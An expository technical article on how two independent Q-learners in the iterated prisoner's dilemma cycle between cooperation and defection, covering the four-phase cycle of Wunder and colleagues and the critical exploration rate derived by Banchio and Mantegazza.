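# Cycling between cooperation and defection in independent Q-learning on the iterated prisoner's dilemma

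## Two Q-learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. In the iterated version, the same two players play repeatedly. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a method for learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. When two Q-learning programs play the iterated game against each other, they may end in permanent defection, cooperate for very long stretches, or move back and forth between the two. The outcome depends on how often each program tries the action it currently rates lower, how fast it revises its estimates, how much weight it gives to future rewards, what values it starts from, and whether it remembers the previous round.

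Much of the recent work on this question comes from economics. Firms increasingly let learning software set prices and auction bids, and two programs that learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma resemble two sellers that keep prices high without agreeing to. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, and Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, both study the game for this reason.

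### The game

Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) uses the following payoffs.

| A player's payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
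| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 4 | P = 1 |

A player gets 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating if the other defects. Defection therefore dominates in a single round, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Each player then gets 1, compared with 3 under mutual cooperation. Some authors also require T + S to be less than 2R, so that players who take turns exploiting each other get less than steady cooperators. These payoffs meet that condition, since taking turns gives each player an average of 2 a round.

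### The learning rule

The simplest Q-learner keeps one number for each action, Q_C for cooperating and Q_D for defecting. Each number is a running estimate of the long-run reward from that action. After playing action a and receiving payoff r, the learner revises the estimate as follows:

Q_a ← Q_a + α [ r + γ · max(Q_C, Q_D) − Q_a ]

The bracket is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that difference added to the estimate in each update. With α = 0.1, an old estimate of 3 and new evidence of 4 give a new estimate of 3.1. Loosely speaking, a small α gives the learner a long memory, because at α = 0.1 each past payoff keeps 90% of its weight every time the same action is updated again.

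The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward that arrives s rounds from now is multiplied by γ^s, so a steady payoff of 3 per round is worth 3/(1 − γ) in total, or 30 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0, only the current round counts and the same stream is worth 3.

The update rule does not refer to the other player. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) called programs that update only from their own actions and rewards "independent learners". They contrasted these with joint-action learners, which estimate a value for each combination of moves and keep statistics on how the others play. The iterated prisoner's dilemma studies discussed here use independent learners.

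### Two ways to explore

A learner that always chose the greedy action, the one with the higher estimated value, might never find out that the other action had become better. Exploration rules prevent this by adding some randomness to its choices.

Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the learner picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action, the one with the higher Q-value. With two actions, half of the random picks are the greedy action, so the learner takes the other action with probability ε/2. If Q_C = 2.9, Q_D = 3.0 and ε = 0.1, the learner defects with probability 0.95 and cooperates with probability 0.05. These probabilities would be the same if Q_C were 1, because only the ranking of the Q-values matters.

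Boltzmann exploration makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. The probability of cooperating is then 1/(1 + exp((Q_D − Q_C)/τ)). For the same two estimates, this is 47.5% at τ = 1 and 27% at τ = 0.1. If Q_C were 1 instead, it would be 12% at τ = 1. Small changes in the estimates therefore produce small changes in behaviour, whereas an epsilon-greedy learner jumps from 5% to 95% cooperation when Q_C overtakes Q_D.

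Many studies shrink ε or τ during play, so that the learners eventually stop exploring. Meylahn and Schäfer keep exploration constant because software in a changing market has to keep adapting. Researchers can ask which pattern of play the learners settle into when exploration fades, but under constant exploration the learners may never settle, so the natural question is how much time they spend in each pattern.

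### Memory, and discounting without it

A learner with only Q_C and Q_D is memoryless. Its estimates reflect past payoffs, but it cannot make its next move depend on what its partner just did. Waltman and Kaymak (2006) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* that without memory no player can punish a defection, so permanent mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium even when the game is repeated. Fear of retaliation therefore cannot explain any cooperation between memoryless learners.

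A memory-one learner keeps an estimate for each action after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round, eight in all. Its greedy actions form a strategy, such as win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise. Two actions in four situations give 16 such strategies, so two learners can form 256 pairs. For these learners, γ has its ordinary meaning because each move helps determine the next situation. The max in the update is taken over the estimates for that new situation.

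The meaning of γ is less obvious for a memoryless learner. Such a learner is always in the same state, so in its model of the world, its current action cannot change its expected future rewards. Waltman and Kaymak therefore set γ to 0. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, keep γ and interpret it as the learner's estimate of the probability that the game continues for another round.

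The discount factor γ affects the difference between the two actions' estimates during learning, but not once both estimates have caught up with a partner whose behaviour stays fixed. At that point γ·max Q adds the same amount to each estimate, because the term is the same whichever action the learner has just played. If the partner becomes more cooperative during learning, enough to raise the expected payoff of either action by 1, both estimates should rise by 1 at γ = 0 and by 5 at γ = 0.8. An action that the learner seldom plays receives this correction late, so its estimate is further off when γ is larger. Among Boltzmann learners, this effect is enough for γ to determine whether play settles or oscillates.

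### The estimate that goes stale

The delay occurs because the learner updates only its estimate for the action it has just played. At ε = 0.1, the greedy action receives 19 updates for every one that the other action receives. With α = 0.1, an estimate needs about seven updates to close half the distance to a new target, which takes seven or eight rounds for the greedy action and around 140 for the other. Meanwhile, the other action's estimate still reflects the partner's earlier behavior.

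A single round of mutual defection can switch both learners to cooperation. Suppose both are memoryless, with α = 0.1, γ = 0, Q_C = 2.9 and Q_D = 3.0. Defection is the greedy action for both, so both defect and each receives 1. Each Q_D drops to 3.0 + 0.1 × (1 − 3.0) = 2.8. Neither learner played C, so each Q_C stays at 2.9 and is now higher than Q_D. In the next round both cooperate, each receives 3, and each Q_C rises to 2.91.

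The Q_C of 2.9 was far too high for cooperation with a defecting partner, which earns 0. But both learners had made the same error and acted on it in the same round, so they cooperated together and each earned 3. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the errors of independently exploring learners "spontaneous coupling". It disappears if each learner also updates the value of the action it did not play, using the payoff that action would have earned. Q_C would then have fallen to 2.61 in the round of mutual defection, below the Q_D of 2.8, and the gap would have widened with every further round.

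Cooperation does not last in this example either, because exploration disrupts it. An agent that occasionally tries D against a cooperating partner earns a reward of 4. Two such trials raise Q_D from 2.8 to 2.92 and then to 3.03, while Q_C cannot exceed 3, the reward for mutual cooperation.

The learners rarely make these trials in the same round, so actual paths are less regular than the symmetrical one. When only one learner tries defection, its partner receives 0, and the partner's Q_C falls from 3 to 2.7. In the following calculation, A and B both start at Q_C = 3.0 and Q_D = 2.8, A explores once, and both then act greedily.

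| Round | A plays | B plays | A's Q_C / Q_D afterwards | B's Q_C / Q_D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D (trial) | C | 3.00 / 2.92 | 2.70 / 2.80 |
| 2 | C | D | 2.70 / 2.92 | 2.70 / 2.92 |
| 3 | D | D | 2.70 / 2.73 | 2.70 / 2.73 |
| 4 | D | D | 2.70 / 2.56 | 2.70 / 2.56 |
| 5 | C | C | 2.73 / 2.56 | 2.73 / 2.56 |

A's exploratory defection makes B defect, although B was not exploring. B's defection then makes A defect, and two rounds of mutual defection bring both back to cooperation. This outcome depends on the starting values. If both Q_D values had been 2.5, B's Q_C of 2.7 would have stayed higher and cooperation would have continued. Another exploratory move at the wrong moment could also prolong the period in which one learner defects while the other cooperates. Wunder and colleagues worked out the full cycle for the limiting case of very small learning steps.

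Here, cycling means that the greedy actions or the action probabilities move repeatedly between cooperation and defection, regularly or irregularly. Lock-in means that play settles on cooperation and stays there, and collapse means that it settles on mutual defection after a period of cooperation. The example also indicates how collapse can happen. Mutual defection pulls Q_D down towards 1 but no further, so if both Q_C values have already fallen below 1, only a lucky run of trials could make cooperation the greedy action again. Lock-in is harder to establish from a simulation, because cooperation may last a very long time and still break down, a pattern that Goll and colleagues call metastable.

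### Three measures of cooperation

Studies measure cooperation in different ways. Some use the greedy action. Banchio and Mantegazza, for example, count the share of the last 20,000 rounds of a 100,000-round run in which Q_C is at least as high as Q_D. Goll and colleagues track the action probabilities, which suit Boltzmann learners because they change smoothly. Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time the learners spend in each of the four outcomes and in each pair of strategies.

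For an epsilon-greedy pair at ε = 0.1, the measures stay fairly close. If cooperation is greedy for both throughout, mutual cooperation occurs in 90% of rounds (0.95 squared), and in nearly all the others exactly one player defects. For Boltzmann learners, the measures can differ widely. With Q_C = 3.1, Q_D = 3.0 and τ = 1 for both learners, cooperation is always the greedy action, yet each learner cooperates with probability 0.52 and mutual cooperation occurs in only 28% of rounds.

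Classifying runs by a threshold can obscure cycling as much as averaging does. Banchio and Mantegazza also classify a run as having learned the Nash equilibrium when mutual defection fills more than half of its rounds, so a run that cycles and spends 40% of its time in mutual defection does not count. Two learners that alternate between long spells of cooperation and defection can also have the same time share of one half as two that mix from round to round, so telling these cases apart requires the path of play over time.

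### Why the convergence proofs do not carry over

Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-Learning* (1992) that a single learner's estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 under a few conditions. Rewards must be bounded, and the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do. The environment must be a fixed Markov process, which means that the average reward and the chances of moving to each next state depend only on the current state and action.

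A constant α violates the condition on learning rates because the sum of its squares is infinite, though a constant rate can still work in a deterministic environment. The larger problem is that the partner's behavior changes. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating pays 3p on average and defecting pays 1 + 3p. As p falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the value of cooperating drops from 2.85 to 0.15 and that of defecting from 3.85 to 1.15. Defecting is always worth 1 more, but both values fall by 2.7, so a learner that compares a fresh estimate of one action with an old estimate of the other can easily rank them in the wrong order. Memory of the last round does not restore the guarantee, because the last pair of moves does not reveal the partner's Q-values, which determine how the partner will respond.

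Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested various Q-learners against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the opponent's last move, and all of them learned to play optimally. They all had difficulty against another Q-learner, though those with longer histories and longer exploration schedules did best.

Two memoryless Q-learners can settle on mutual cooperation. Waltman and Kaymak prove this for some payoffs in the extreme case of α = 1 and exploration close to zero, although they cite earlier experiments in which memoryless learners always ended in defection. They also set out the argument for expecting defection: once both learners have stopped changing, each faces a stationary environment, where Q-learning finds the best response, and a memoryless learner's best response is to defect. This argument assumes that each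 learner has sampled both actions often enough, under current conditions, to rank them correctly, and a learner that hardly explores has not. The argument also doesn't apply to learners that never settle. Predicting their behavior requires following both sets of Q-values together, four numbers for a memoryless pair and sixteen for a pair with one round of memory.

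## Differential equations for epsilon-greedy learners: the four-phase cycle

The four Q-values of a memoryless pair move in random jumps, which makes their path hard to calculate. When the learning rate α is very small, the Q-values barely change over many rounds, so the random trials average out and each estimate moves by its expected amount. In the limit as α shrinks to zero, the path obeys a set of differential equations. Gomes and Kowalczyk (2009) derived equations of this kind in *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning with ǫ-greedy Exploration*. A year later, Wunder and colleagues used a similar set to analyze the prisoner's dilemma and found a four-phase cycle in which cooperation breaks down and returns.

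### From the update rule to the equations

Gomes and Kowalczyk start with a learner whose partner never changes. If an action earns V on average, repeated updates move its estimate towards V along an exponential curve. In their model of two learners, V depends on the partner's current greedy action, so it jumps whenever that action changes. And because a learner updates only the action it plays, each estimate approaches V at a speed proportional to the probability of playing that action, though this probability doesn't affect V itself.

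Let one unit of time be 1/α rounds, or ten rounds at α = 0.1. Let V_CD be the expected payoff from cooperating with a partner whose greedy action is D, and define V_CC, V_DC and V_DD in the same way, with the player's own action first. When C is greedy for both players, A and B, the equations of Wunder and colleagues are:

A: dQ_C/dt = (1 − ε/2) · [V_CC + γQ_C − Q_C]

A: dQ_D/dt = (ε/2) · [V_DC + γQ_C − Q_D]

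B: dQ_C/dt = (1 − ε/2) · [V_CC + γQ_C − Q_C]

B: dQ_D/dt = (ε/2) · [V_DC + γQ_C − Q_D]

Here V_CC = (1 − ε/2)R + (ε/2)S and V_DC = (1 − ε/2)T + (ε/2)P, because the partner explores too. Each player's equations contain only that player's own Q-values, so the players affect each other only through their greedy actions, which determine the V terms.

When a player's greedy action changes, the estimate that was updating quickly starts updating slowly and the other speeds up, while the targets of the partner's estimates rise or fall. The system therefore needs four sets of equations, one for each pair of greedy actions, and it switches between them whenever either player's Q_C and Q_D cross. For the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0, player A's estimates change as follows.

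| Greedy actions (A, B) | A's Q_C moves towards | Rate | A's Q_D moves towards | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2.85 | 0.95 | 3.85 | 0.05 |
| C, D | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| D, C | 2.85 | 0.05 | 3.85 | 0.95 |
| D, D | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.95 |

In this limit, joint cooperation cannot last forever, because the target for Q_D is always 1 higher than the target for Q_C. Q_D would eventually pass Q_C, and defection would become greedy. One-sided defection cannot last either, because the cooperating player's Q_C moves toward 0.15 and its Q_D toward 1.15. The targets agree with the greedy actions that produce them only under mutual defection. This leaves open whether play reaches mutual defection and stays there.

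Gomes and Kowalczyk tested their model on a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, using α = 0.1 and ε = 0.4. One learner started with C greedy and the other with D greedy, with all four initial Q-values set to 0 or 1. The cooperator's two Q-values crossed shortly after round 20, and both players defected from then on. The median Q-values over 5,000 simulated runs closely followed the predicted curves, but their corners were rounded where the model's are sharp, because the round of the crossing varied between runs.

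The second test used a game with no pure-strategy equilibrium. The model predicted continuing cycles, and the learners did cycle in an individual run. The medians of 5,000 runs appeared to settle because taking medians across runs smoothed the cycles away.

### When the two estimates are equal

The equations above assume that each player has one greedy action, so they need an extra rule for when Q_C = Q_D. Suppose both of A's estimates are 2.5 and B's greedy action is D. If C is greedy for A, Q_C falls at 0.95 × (2.5 − 0.15), or about 2.2 per unit of time, while Q_D falls at only 0.07. Q_C immediately drops below Q_D, and D becomes greedy. Now Q_D falls at about 1.3 and Q_C at 0.12, so C becomes greedy again. A keeps switching, more often the smaller α is, and both estimates fall together along the line Q_C = Q_D.

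Mathematicians call this Filippov sliding. The requirement that both estimates fall equally fast determines how often A plays each action. With both at a value q and γ = 0, A defects in a share φ of rounds:

φ = (q − V_CD) / [(q − V_CD) + (q − V_DD)]

At q = 2.5 this is 2.35/3.70, or 64%. The share rises as the estimates fall, but an epsilon-greedy learner at ε = 0.1 can't defect in more than 95% of rounds, and φ reaches 95% at q ≈ 1.21. Below that level A can no longer slide, and D stays its greedy action for as long as B keeps defecting.

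This is the first of three thresholds in the analysis by Wunder and colleagues, who write it as

Q_DD = [(1 − ε/2)V_DD − (ε/2)V_CD] / [(1 − ε)(1 − γ)]

For the numbers used here, Q_DD = (0.95 × 1.15 − 0.05 × 0.15)/0.9 ≈ 1.21. Under mutual defection, a falling Q_D can meet Q_C only above this level, and when it does, the player returns to cooperation. If both players' Q_C values are too low for that, mutual defection is permanent in these equations, although with finite learning steps a chance run of trials can still end it.

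Sliding requires falling estimates. When both are rising, the greedy one rises faster because the learner plays it more often, and it pulls away. This gives cooperation its temporary hold. Suppose C is greedy for both players and one player's Q_C and Q_D are almost equal at q. Q_C then rises at 0.95 × (2.85 − q) and Q_D at 0.05 × (3.85 − q), so Q_C pulls ahead if q is below the cooperation threshold:

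Q_CT = [(1 − ε/2)V_CC − (ε/2)V_DC] / [(1 − ε)(1 − γ)]

Here Q_CT = (0.95 × 2.85 − 0.05 × 3.85)/0.9 ≈ 2.79. A player whose nearly equal estimates are at 2.5 can cooperate for a long time, whereas one whose estimates are at 2.82 will soon defect. Both thresholds are proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.9 they are ten times as high as at γ = 0, about 12.1 and 27.9.

### The four phases

In phase I, which Wunder and colleagues call "peaceful cooperation", C is the greedy action for both players. Each player's Q_C settles near 2.85 while occasional defections slowly raise Q_D. Eventually Q_D reaches Q_C for one player, whom we call player A.

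A's greedy action then changes to D, and phase II ("aggressive war") begins. B is still cooperating, so A's Q_D rises quickly towards 3.85. B's Q_C falls at about 2.6 per unit of time and soon meets B's Q_D, at which point B starts to slide. While sliding, B defects in a little over 60% of rounds. A's defections then earn only about 2.15 on average, well below A's Q_D, so A's Q_D falls until it meets A's Q_C.

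Both players now have equal estimates, and neither has a settled greedy action. In this third phase, "domination", play alternates between mutual cooperation and defection by one player. A gains each time it defects against B's cooperation, and B has to defect twice to cancel that gain. After B's second defection, both players return to cooperation, which exposes B to A's next defection, and B's estimates continue to fall.

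Phase IV, "rebellion", starts once B's estimates are so low that defection is stable against A's mixture of cooperation and defection. The condition is the same as for Q_DD, except that B's expected payoffs are against a partner who defects in a share φ of rounds, so the defection threshold, Q_DT, varies with φ. If A's estimates are between 2 and 2.85, A defects in 61% to 69% of rounds and Q_DT lies between 2.0 and 2.2. When B's estimates are below Q_DT, its estimate for D, the greedy action, falls more slowly than its estimate for the rarely played C, so B keeps defecting and A's estimates fall.

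As they fall, A defects more often and B's defections earn less. B's Q_D soon drops to its Q_C, and B starts cooperating again. If A's estimates have also fallen below Q_CT by then, Q_C pulls ahead of Q_D for both players as soon as C is greedy for both, and phase I begins again. In the run that Wunder and colleagues plotted, the pair went through all four phases within the first ten units of time, and the estimates were about 2.1 in phase IV.

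### When rebellion ends in lasting defection

A longer phase IV can lead to collapse. For this to happen, B would have to keep defecting until A's estimates were low enough for A to defect in turn, and the two would have to swap roles in this way before C became the greedy action for both. Mutual defection is certain once one player can keep D as its greedy action against a partner whose greedy action is also D.

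With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, a phase IV that begins just below Q_DT is too short for A to reach Q_DD. A's estimates would take more than four time units of unbroken greedy defection by B to fall from 2.8 to 1.21. During that time, B's payoff from defecting would fall from about 2.15 to 1.15, pulling down its Q_D, while its Q_C would fall by only about 0.3. B would therefore return to cooperation long before A reached Q_DD.

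If phase IV starts later, B's estimates are further below Q_DT when it begins, B defects for longer, and collapse becomes more likely. In the prisoner's dilemma, the exchange of blows in phase III determines the length of the delay. Wunder and colleagues note that once the starting point of phase IV is known, following one cycle is enough to tell whether play will converge.

They also give a condition on the thresholds. If Q_CT is no higher than Q_DT for one of the players, that player has nothing to lose by defecting, and if this lasts long enough, a chain of defections can lead both players to mutual defection. The payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 never meet this condition, because a sliding player always defects in more than half of rounds, which keeps Q_DT below 2.56, while Q_CT is 2.79. A stronger temptation to defect can raise Q_DT above Q_CT. With T = 5.5, the other payoffs unchanged and A's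 estimates at 2.8, Q_DT is about 2.76 and Q_CT about 2.72.

### Starting values and Theorem 6

The general result, Theorem 6, covers two-action games in which at least one player has a dominant action and some outcome pays both players more than the equilibrium does. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. According to the theorem, play always converges to the equilibrium from some starting values. From all others, it never settles on any strategy, and both players earn more on average than at the equilibrium.

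Wunder and colleagues support the theorem with a proof sketch, some parts of which are stronger than others. The claim about average payoffs is well supported at γ = 0. Each update moves an estimate towards the payoff just received, so if the estimate stays bounded, its long-run average must equal the average of the payoffs used to update it. A player whose estimates never fall below 1.21 therefore earns at least 1.21 per round on average, compared with 1.1 when both players' greedy action is D at ε = 0.1.

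The sketch identifies the region of starting values from which mutual defection is inevitable. For higher starting values, the outcome depends on when phase IV begins, and the sketch gives no general formula for that time.

Low starting values alone are not enough to bring about defection, although Wunder and colleagues describe them as leading to it. Which action is greedy at the start also matters. If both players start with Q_C = 0.5 and Q_D = 0.4, both cooperate, Q_C climbs quickly to 2.85, and Q_D takes about 25 units of time to catch up. If the values are swapped, both players defect from the start and never stop.

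The prisoner's dilemma test by Gomes and Kowalczyk is consistent with this. At their payoffs and ε = 0.4, Q_DD is 2.2, well above the value of about 0.7 at which the cooperator's two estimates met. Defection was therefore bound to last once that player had switched, so the test provides little evidence about whether learners that start from higher values cycle.

### How much of the time the players cooperate

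For pairs that keep cycling, less exploration means longer cooperation. Wunder and colleagues state, without proof, that the time spent in the cooperative outcome is proportional to 1/ε. They conclude that play converges to cooperation as ε approaches zero.

Phase I ends when Q_D reaches the level where Q_C has settled, and Q_D moves at a rate of only ε/2. Its climb from 2.1 takes about 11 units of time at ε = 0.1 and about 127 at ε = 0.01. The other three phases depend mainly on updates to actions the players choose often, and those updates are not slower at smaller ε. As ε shrinks, cooperation therefore fills a growing share of each cycle, though each spell of cooperation still ends.

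The conclusion applies only to pairs that cycle. A pair already in mutual defection below Q_DD stays there, however small ε is. Frequent exploration keeps both estimates up to date, and above a critical exploration rate, pairs stop returning to cooperation.

Wunder and colleagues also solved the equations numerically for 100 units of time, or a million small steps, with α = 0.0001, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0. From the chosen starting values, the pair did not converge, and the players cooperated most of the time. Their average rewards were about 2.75 and 2.45, compared with 1.0 at the Nash equilibrium. At this level of exploration, a pair whose greedy action was always C would average 2.9, so the breakdowns lowered the less successful player's average reward by only about 0.45 per round. Larger values of α produced the same patterns with more noise. In the limit, α does not affect the outcome because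 it only determines how many rounds make up a unit of time.

### Why gradient learners defect

The comparison figure of 1.0 comes from a different kind of learner. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2000) analyses players who directly adjust their probabilities of choosing each action. At every step, each player changes its probability in the direction that raises its expected payoff against the partner's current strategy. The method assumes both players know the payoffs and can see each other's probabilities.

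Let p be a player's probability of cooperating and q its partner's. The slope of the player's expected payoff with respect to p is

q · (R + P − S − T) − (P − S)

For the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the first bracket is zero and the slope is −1 whatever the partner does. Both players reduce p at a constant speed until it reaches zero, so a pair that starts at 95% cooperation always defects after 0.95 units of time. In other prisoner's dilemmas the slope varies with q but is always negative, because defection is dominant.

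Singh and colleagues proved that in any two-player, two-action game, gradient learners with infinitely small steps earn the payoffs of some Nash equilibrium on average, even when their strategies never settle. Q-learners can do better in the prisoner's dilemma because their information is less accurate. A gradient learner compares C and D against its partner's current strategy, whereas a Q-learner's outdated estimate of C's value draws the pair back to cooperation.

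### Do the two sets of equations agree?

Banchio and Mantegazza describe the approximations in the two earlier papers as "mutually inconsistent" but do not explain the remark. For an action that a player chooses with probability x, the two equations are:

Gomes and Kowalczyk: dQ/dt = x · α · [V − Q]

Wunder and colleagues: dQ/dt = x · [V + γ · max(Q_C, Q_D) − Q]

The α in the first equation only changes the unit of time, but the γ term changes the Q-values. Gomes and Kowalczyk state the full Q-learning rule and then drop future rewards, on the grounds that the game has a single state. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, lengthy cooperation would move Q_C towards 2.85 in their model and 28.5 in the model of Wunder and colleagues. Banchio and Mantegazza include the γ term in the equations they derive themselves. At γ = 0 all three sets of equations are the same apart from the unit of time, so the inconsistency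 does not affect the thresholds calculated here or the numerical run in which the pair kept cycling.

The papers also treat ties differently. Gomes and Kowalczyk calculate the path in steps of finite size and give no rule for equal estimates, so their path crosses back and forth over the line Q_C = Q_D instead of sliding along it. The equation printed by Wunder and colleagues for the partner of a sliding player omits the term that subtracts the current estimate. Without that term, the partner's Q-values could never fall when payoffs are positive. Their threshold formulas include the term, which suggests the omission is a misprint.

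### How secure is the cycle?

Phase III is the least secure step in the analysis. When only one player slides, the only unknown is the share of time that its greedy action is D, and the condition that its two estimates stay equal determines that share. When both slide, time is divided among four pairs of greedy actions. The four shares sum to one, which leaves three unknowns, but there are only two conditions, one for each player. The differential equations therefore no longer determine a unique path.

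Wunder and colleagues avoid this by keeping the updates discrete while α shrinks, and they warn that the choice of convention can affect whether play converges in the long run. Banchio and Mantegazza use a different convention, giving each player its own share and multiplying the two. This gives a unique path where all four sets of equations push towards equal estimates, and they find no resting point on it. This supports the claim that play keeps moving but does not establish the order of the phases.

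The claim that the cycle is chaotic rests on numerical evidence. In a chaotic system, two paths that start almost at the same point diverge until they are unrelated. Wunder and colleagues report that their pair of learners met the conditions for chaos, and plot a path that never repeats. Banchio and Mantegazza tested for chaos more directly by following two paths with slightly different starting values. The distance between them grew by 20 orders of magnitude, and the growth became exponential once the paths reached a line where greedy actions change. Another of their paths spent over 90% of its time in a small region where Q_C and Q_D were nearly equal for both players. If the system is chaotic, the equations can predict the order of the phases and roughly how much cooperation to expect, but not who will be cooperating far in the future.

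The four phases also occur only if the players differ in some way. If A and B start with the same Q-values, the equations keep those values identical, and neither player can defect before the other. The players then move only between joint cooperation and joint defection, a simpler case that Banchio and Mantegazza solved exactly.

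## The exploration rate below which memoryless learners keep returning to cooperation

Banchio and Mantegazza found that, for players with identical starting values, each set of payoffs in their game has a critical exploration rate. A pair can keep returning to cooperation indefinitely below this rate, but every pair ends in mutual defection above it.

### The shared-pool game

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player has 2 dollars and either cooperates by putting them into a shared pool or defects by keeping them. The pool grows by a factor of g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally, even if only one of them contributed. The payoffs are therefore R = 2g, S = g, T = 2 + g and P = 2. Defecting always earns 2 − g more than cooperating, while mutual cooperation earns each player 2g − 2 more than mutual defection, so a higher g reduces the temptation to defect and increases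 the benefit of mutual cooperation.

The payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 belong to the same family. At g = 1.5 the pool game has T = 3.5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1.5, and doubling these and subtracting 3 gives 4, 3, 1 and 0. If the starting Q-values change in the same way, this rescaling doesn't affect which Q-value is higher, so epsilon-greedy learners behave identically in both games.

Banchio and Mantegazza ran 100 simulations of 100,000 rounds for each of 11 values of g, with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. They drew random starting Q-values above 2g/(1 − γ), the value of permanent mutual cooperation. These optimistic values make learners try both actions early, because nearly every payoff lowers the estimate of the action just played. Pairs learned to defect only at low values of g. At higher values, cooperation was the greedy action most of the time, with short spells of mutual defection at irregular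 intervals.

### A cycle that shrinks to a point

To explain these runs, Banchio and Mantegazza derive differential equations using a theorem that Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 about random processes with many small jumps. They let the learners play n rounds per unit of time on average and divide every update by n. As n grows, the random path stays closer to the solution of the equations, which they call the fluid limit. The theorem applies over any fixed length of time during which neither greedy action changes. When a greedy action changes, they use Filippov's rule for sliding along the line Q_C = Q_D.

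When both players start with the same values, one pair of estimates, Q_C and Q_D, describes them both. Suppose the two estimates are equal, and let v be their common value multiplied by 1 − γ, which converts it to a payoff per round. At g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the estimates change as follows.

| Greedy action of both players | Rate of change of Q_C | Rate of change of Q_D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.95 × (3.51 − v) | 0.05 × (3.71 − v) |
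| D | 0.05 × (1.89 − v) | 0.95 × (2.09 − v) |

At v ≈ 3.509, Q_C rises at 0.0006 and Q_D at 0.010 when C is greedy, so Q_D overtakes Q_C. When D is greedy, Q_C falls at 0.081 and Q_D at 1.35, so Q_C overtakes Q_D. These rises and falls cancel if the players spend about 99.3% of their time with C greedy and 0.7% with D greedy. At γ = 0.9, this balance occurs at a Q-value of 35.1, close to the value of permanent mutual cooperation (36) and far above that of permanent mutual defection (20).

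Banchio and Mantegazza call this point a pseudo-steady state, and it represents the cycle in continuous time. Learners with a finite α make small loops around it, and the loops shrink as α does. In the continuous-time limit, both estimates are constant, and so is the mixture of the two greedy actions. Cooperation's share of the mixture corresponds to the share of time a cycling pair spends cooperating.

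### The critical rate

For any g and ε, the resting point on the line is at

v = 1 + g + √[ (g − 1)(g − 1 − εg + ε²g/2) ]

The expression under the root falls as ε rises. It reaches zero at the critical exploration rate

ε* = 1 − √[ (2 − g)/g ]

Above this rate, the expression is negative, no resting point exists on the line, and the estimates can settle only at mutual defection. The table gives the critical rate for three values of g, with the predicted share of time that C is the greedy action at ε = 0.1.

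| g | T, R, P, S | Critical rate | Predicted share at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.2, 2.4, 2, 1.2 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.5 | 3.5, 3, 2, 1.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 | 0.67 | 99% |

Most studies of Q-learning in games use an ε of 0.1 or less. At 0.1, the formula allows cooperation whenever g exceeds about 1.105, so it rules out the cycle only in games with a strong temptation to defect. Banchio and Mantegazza state the condition backwards in two passages of their preprint, as if cooperation required a high enough exploration rate. Their proposition and its proof state it as we do here, and a later draft corrects one of the two passages.

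The thresholds that Wunder and colleagues derived explain why such a rate exists. Cooperation can take hold only if the two estimates meet between the thresholds Q_DD and Q_CT. For the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, this window runs from 1.21 to 2.79 at ε = 0.1. More exploration raises the lower threshold and reduces the upper one, until both equal 2 at ε = 0.42.

Cooperation ends abruptly once exploration exceeds the critical rate. At g = 1.8, the predicted share of cooperation is 99% at ε = 0.1, 90% at ε = 0.5, 79% at ε = 0.6 and exactly one half at the critical rate of 0.67. Just above that rate, the pair defects permanently. A designer who raised ε slowly would see only a moderate decline in cooperation before it disappeared.

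For the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in Gomes and Kowalczyk's prisoner's dilemma test, the equations for identical learners give a critical rate of about 0.35. They used ε = 0.4, so a pair with identical starting values would have ended in defection whatever those values were.

### Starting values still matter below the critical rate

Low exploration makes the cycle possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the resting point in mutual defection exists at every exploration rate. A pair's starting values determine whether it reaches that point or the cycle. The optimistic values in the main simulations always lead to the cycle if ε is below the critical rate, since both estimates start high and fall until they meet, still far above Q_DD. Those runs therefore measure how much a cycling pair cooperates, but they provide little evidence about how often pairs with other starting values begin to cycle.

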